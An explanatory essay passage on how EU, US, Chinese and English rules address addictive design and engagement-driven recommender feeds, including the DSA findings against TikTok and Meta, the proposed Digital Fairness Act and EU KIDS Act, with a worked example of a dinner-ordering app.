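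That February 2026 finding concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised" recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists warning signs that TikTok allegedly disregarded, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. Users can easily dismiss its time reminders, and its parental controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks, disable infinite scroll over time and adapt the recommender. Creatives Unite's *Europe Orders TikTok to Overhaul 'Addictive' Design in New Ruling* reports that TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform.

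In July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Facebook and Instagram, and told Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta disagrees, and told CNN that parents can use its Teen Accounts to block Instagram at night and cap daily use at 15 minutes (Duffy, *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*).

Duffy also describes a report in which researchers at New York University and Northeastern University judged 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools to be broken or too hard for a young person to find. They criticised how easily teenagers could dismiss a time reminder. Meta replied that the reminder worked as intended, because it was supposed to leave the decision to teenagers. Regulators and the company therefore agree on what the reminder does, but disagree about whether teenagers should make the final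 decision.

"Less engagement-oriented" doesn't tell Meta what to rank by instead. The third finding, against TikTok in November 2026, is more specific.

### Viewing time against "not interested"

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more a user interacts with them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators deliberately examined videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. One of these may do no harm, so deleting individual videos wouldn't solve the problem. Officials said they knew of no regulator that had taken such action against an engagement-based recommender before.

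The Commission considers two kinds of TikTok's existing safeguards ineffective, those meant to vary the feed and those meant to give users control over it. In its view, users still see similar videos too often. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the complaint about control is that the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices. Martin adds that the button stops working after a while.

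Suppose, for example, that pressing the button takes 5 points off a topic's score and watching a video to the end adds 1. A girl presses the button on a dieting video, then watches five more to the end over the next week because they upset her. The topic is back at its old score, as if she had changed her mind.

The same button worked well in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, but their test accounts didn't linger on a topic while they were rejecting it. When they later did linger, the topic sometimes came back. The people the Commission is worried about linger on a topic and reject it at the same time, so what they see depends on how much weight the recommender gives each signal.

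As remedies, the Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. When a user's behaviour conflicts with her stated preferences, TikTok would follow the stated preferences. This is the easier form of the dilemma, and few people would call this approach paternalism.

The harder case is a user who follows dieting accounts, likes their videos and asks for more. Giving more weight to her explicit preferences would lead TikTok to show her even more dieting videos. Only the complaint about variety applies to her, and to resolve it TikTok would have to show her less of the lawful content she asked for. The DSA permits this because it assesses risk by the effects on health. The Commission is therefore asking TikTok to follow some users' preferences and override others',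 and its remedies don't settle which takes priority.

Removing viewing time as a signal might matter more than strengthening the button, because it would affect every user and few people use such controls. For users who never press the button, TikTok would have to rely on signals such as likes, follows and searches. These take slightly more thought than pausing on a video, although people also like videos on impulse, and KGI counts likes as engagement. The feed would probably become less entertaining for people who were happy with it.

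The strength of the Commission's evidence is hard to judge from outside. Officials told journalists that they had internal documents and had analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, but they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess or reduce a foreseeable risk, not that the feed made any particular person ill. That is a lower standard than researchers must meet to establish that recommendations cause harm.

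TikTok rejects the EU's findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Regular testing should show whether the controls work as TikTok says.

A company can't learn whether a safeguard works without comparing people who have it with people who don't, so testing leaves some users without the safeguard. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, obtained by Bloomberg, about a control group of roughly 10% of users. TikTok withheld some changes from this group that were meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One member of the group was Chase Nasca, an American sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A company can keep such tests small and short, and exclude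 users who are already seeing a lot of harmful material.

### An off switch for adults

On 11 November 2026, five days after the TikTok finding, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and cover every business that deals with consumers, including both the dinner app and TikTok. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it before it becomes law. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

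Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks, which reward people for coming back every day. For adults, companies would largely have to let users turn these features off. They could still leave them on by default, according to *EU vill minska mobilberoendet*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS.

Two less obvious changes may matter as much as the switch. First, consumer law protects people's commercial decisions, and the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is one of them, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). The law could therefore apply when a free video feed misleads a user into staying for another hour. Second, a company that broke the rules on addictive features would be acting unfairly by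 definition. Authorities would no longer need to show that the practice was likely to distort the average consumer's decision (National Law Review, *The Digital Fairness Act*).

This partly answers the industry's main objection, that existing law already covers these harms. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok made this argument to the Commission. Authorities can already treat an addictive feature as unfair, but they have to prove that it is unfair case by case, and the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces doesn't apply where older consumer law does.

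Critics are angriest about the switch. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly because it feared disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, finds this decision hard to accept in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She expects companies to make the switches as tiresome as cookie banners, and people to end up blaming the law. Among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that users opt in to such features. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are not very typical of the public.

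Several members of the European Parliament agree with her. The Belgian Social Democrat Kathleen Van Brempt said the Commission was "placing all the responsibility on the user", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, while the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak spoke of a "historic mistake". Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, says the proposal gives consumers more choice and control.

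The critics are probably right about autoplay. Suppose 30 adults in 100 would be better off without it, the other 70 enjoy it, and nobody changes the setting. Off is then the better default if autoplay harms each of the 30 more than about 2.3 times as much as losing it would harm each of the 70. In practice some people will change the setting, which also favours off. Someone who misses autoplay notices at once and can turn it back on, but someone who watches too much may underestimate the problem, as participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues did, and never look for the setting.

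The same argument is weaker for personalised recommendations, which Van Brempt's group also wants off by default. Turning off autoplay only adds one tap per video, but turning off personalisation may keep a user from finding the videos she came for. In the experiments on articles and on shopping, people did better with a personalised selection than without one. An autoplay switch also wouldn't change what a recommender ranks first. The woman could stop the app's cooking videos from playing by themselves and still find the one most likely to keep her watching at the top.

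The proposal would also ban ten deceptive practices, which should help keep the switch where the user puts it. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, they include fake notifications, deliberately complicated refusals and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An app that asked the woman every evening whether she wanted autoplay back could break that ban.

### Stricter defaults for children

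The Commission's proposed EU KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, would go much further for children by setting the defaults itself. Under-13s could not have social media accounts of their own. Those aged 13 and 14 could have limited "mini" accounts under a parent's supervision, and from 15 they could open an account without a parent's consent. National Law Review's *European Commission Unveils Proposal for EU KIDS Act* adds that services would have to avoid addictive design, apply high-protection settings by default and provide time-management tools that protect sleep and school hours.

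Recommenders that profile minors would also need safeguards, according to National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*. The most direct rule would bar platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials told Martin and other journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

The word "solely" matters because a feed that gave engagement 95% of the weight and survey answers 5% would not rely on engagement alone, but would show children almost the same videos as one that did. The European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* lists earlier, stricter demands from its members, including a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors and an end to recommendations based on profiling. A full ban would be easier to enforce, but it would also remove harmless personalisation, such as football videos for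 a child who keeps watching football.

Treating adults and children differently makes sense if the reason for leaving adults alone is their right to run their own lives, but less so if the reason is that a switch is enough protection. The Belgian MEP Liesbet Sommen asked why the children's rule shouldn't apply to adults too, and an adult with an eating disorder or a gambling problem might ask the same.

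### Juries and state laws in America

The most prominent US decision so far is K.G.M. v. Meta, in which a woman now aged 20, whom the court called Kaley, sued Meta and Google over design that kept her on their platforms as a child. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent by ten votes to two and awarded her $6 million, according to Dagens PS. Both said they would appeal.

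Meta's 70% share comes to $4.2 million, which the company earned in about 11 minutes of 2025. A fine at the EU's 6% cap would be about $12 billion. The verdict matters more as a signal to other claimants and their lawyers than as a financial penalty. A jury decides whether a company harmed one person and doesn't have to say what the recommender should have maximised. A regulator such as the Commission can demand a new design before anyone has proved an injury.

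Settlements can set defaults, however. In August 2026 Meta agreed with 29 states to limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram unless someone changes the setting. In Europe, a default limit for teenagers is still a proposal.

In 2024, New York and California passed laws that require a parent's consent before a platform may give a minor a feed that ranks posts using data about that minor. Both laws make an exception for posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow. Like the Commission, these states give more weight to a deliberate choice than to a record of behaviour. However, parents can consent for their own reasons, such as wanting peace at home.

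California's law faced an immediate court challenge, and in 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules. The constitutional question is whether ranking posts is speech. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts by its own content standards as protected expression, but it left open whether that protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company that overrides its users' clicks to apply its own standards may therefore have a stronger free-speech defence than one that only follows those clicks.

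### China's switch and England's shelves

China has had a general law on recommenders since March 2022. Companies must tell users that an algorithm is choosing for them and explain its basic principles. They must offer either a version that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to turn recommendations off. They must also let users delete the labels the system has attached to them. These duties resemble the DSA's but apply to more than the largest platforms. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

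The Chinese rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values", which gives the state a say in what people see even when they have asked for something else. European and Chinese rules both let users turn off personalised recommendations, but they differ on whose judgement should decide what users see when recommendations are on. Critics of paternalism would cite this as a reason to keep governments out of ranking altogether, although a rule about autoplay is very different from a rule about political values.

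England's rules are the closest to the dinner app's problem because they use a health score. Since October 2022, medium-sized and large retailers may not place certain packaged foods high in fat, sugar or salt at shop entrances, aisle ends or checkouts, or in equivalent places online, which include the home page and the checkout page. The limits apply however the retailer selected the product, so a personalised suggestion for crisps on the home page is as unlawful as a general promotion for them there.

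As an exception, a retailer may list such a product on a customer's favourites page if she has bought it before or marked it as a favourite. The law thus overrides a shopper's habits on the home page but not on the favourites page. This is a sensible compromise if the aim is to stop shops from tempting people who weren't looking for crisps, but it does little for a shopper who habitually buys too many.

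### How far the rules reach a dinner app

The table sorts the main rules by what they do and applies them to the woman's dinner app.

| What the rule does | Rule | Status | Effect on the dinner app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | DSA duty to explain the ranking | In force | The app says that past orders count heavily |
| Offers a choice | DSA feed without profiling | In force for the largest platforms | None below 45 million monthly EU users |
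| Offers a choice | Chinese option to turn off personalisation | In force | A customer in China could turn it off |
| Offers a choice | Digital Fairness Act off switch | Proposed | She could stop autoplay in the cooking videos |
| Sets a default | New York and California feed laws | Enacted, with parts delayed | None, since they concern social feeds |
| Sets a default | KIDS Act protective settings | Proposed | Probably none |
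| Requires lower risks | DSA risk duties | In force, but the findings against TikTok and Meta are preliminary | None below 45 million monthly EU users |
| Forbids | KIDS Act limit on engagement signals | Proposed | Probably none |
| Forbids | English limits on food placement | In force | Packaged sweets may have to leave the home page, but restaurant burgers can stay |

A large enough shop can attract the same kind of scrutiny as a social network. In February 2026 the Commission opened proceedings against the clothing retailer Shein, partly over points that reward users for being active (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*). A dinner app that gave users points for opening it every evening would be similar, and the Digital Fairness Act might require a switch for those points, however small the app.

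None of these rules would require the app to rank the salad above the burger, or even to consider the woman's weight goal. Ordinary consumer law may help her more. If the company advertised that it would help her lose weight and then ignored her goal, it could be misleading her under the 2005 directive. If it made no such promise, she can read in its terms and conditions that her past orders decide what she sees.
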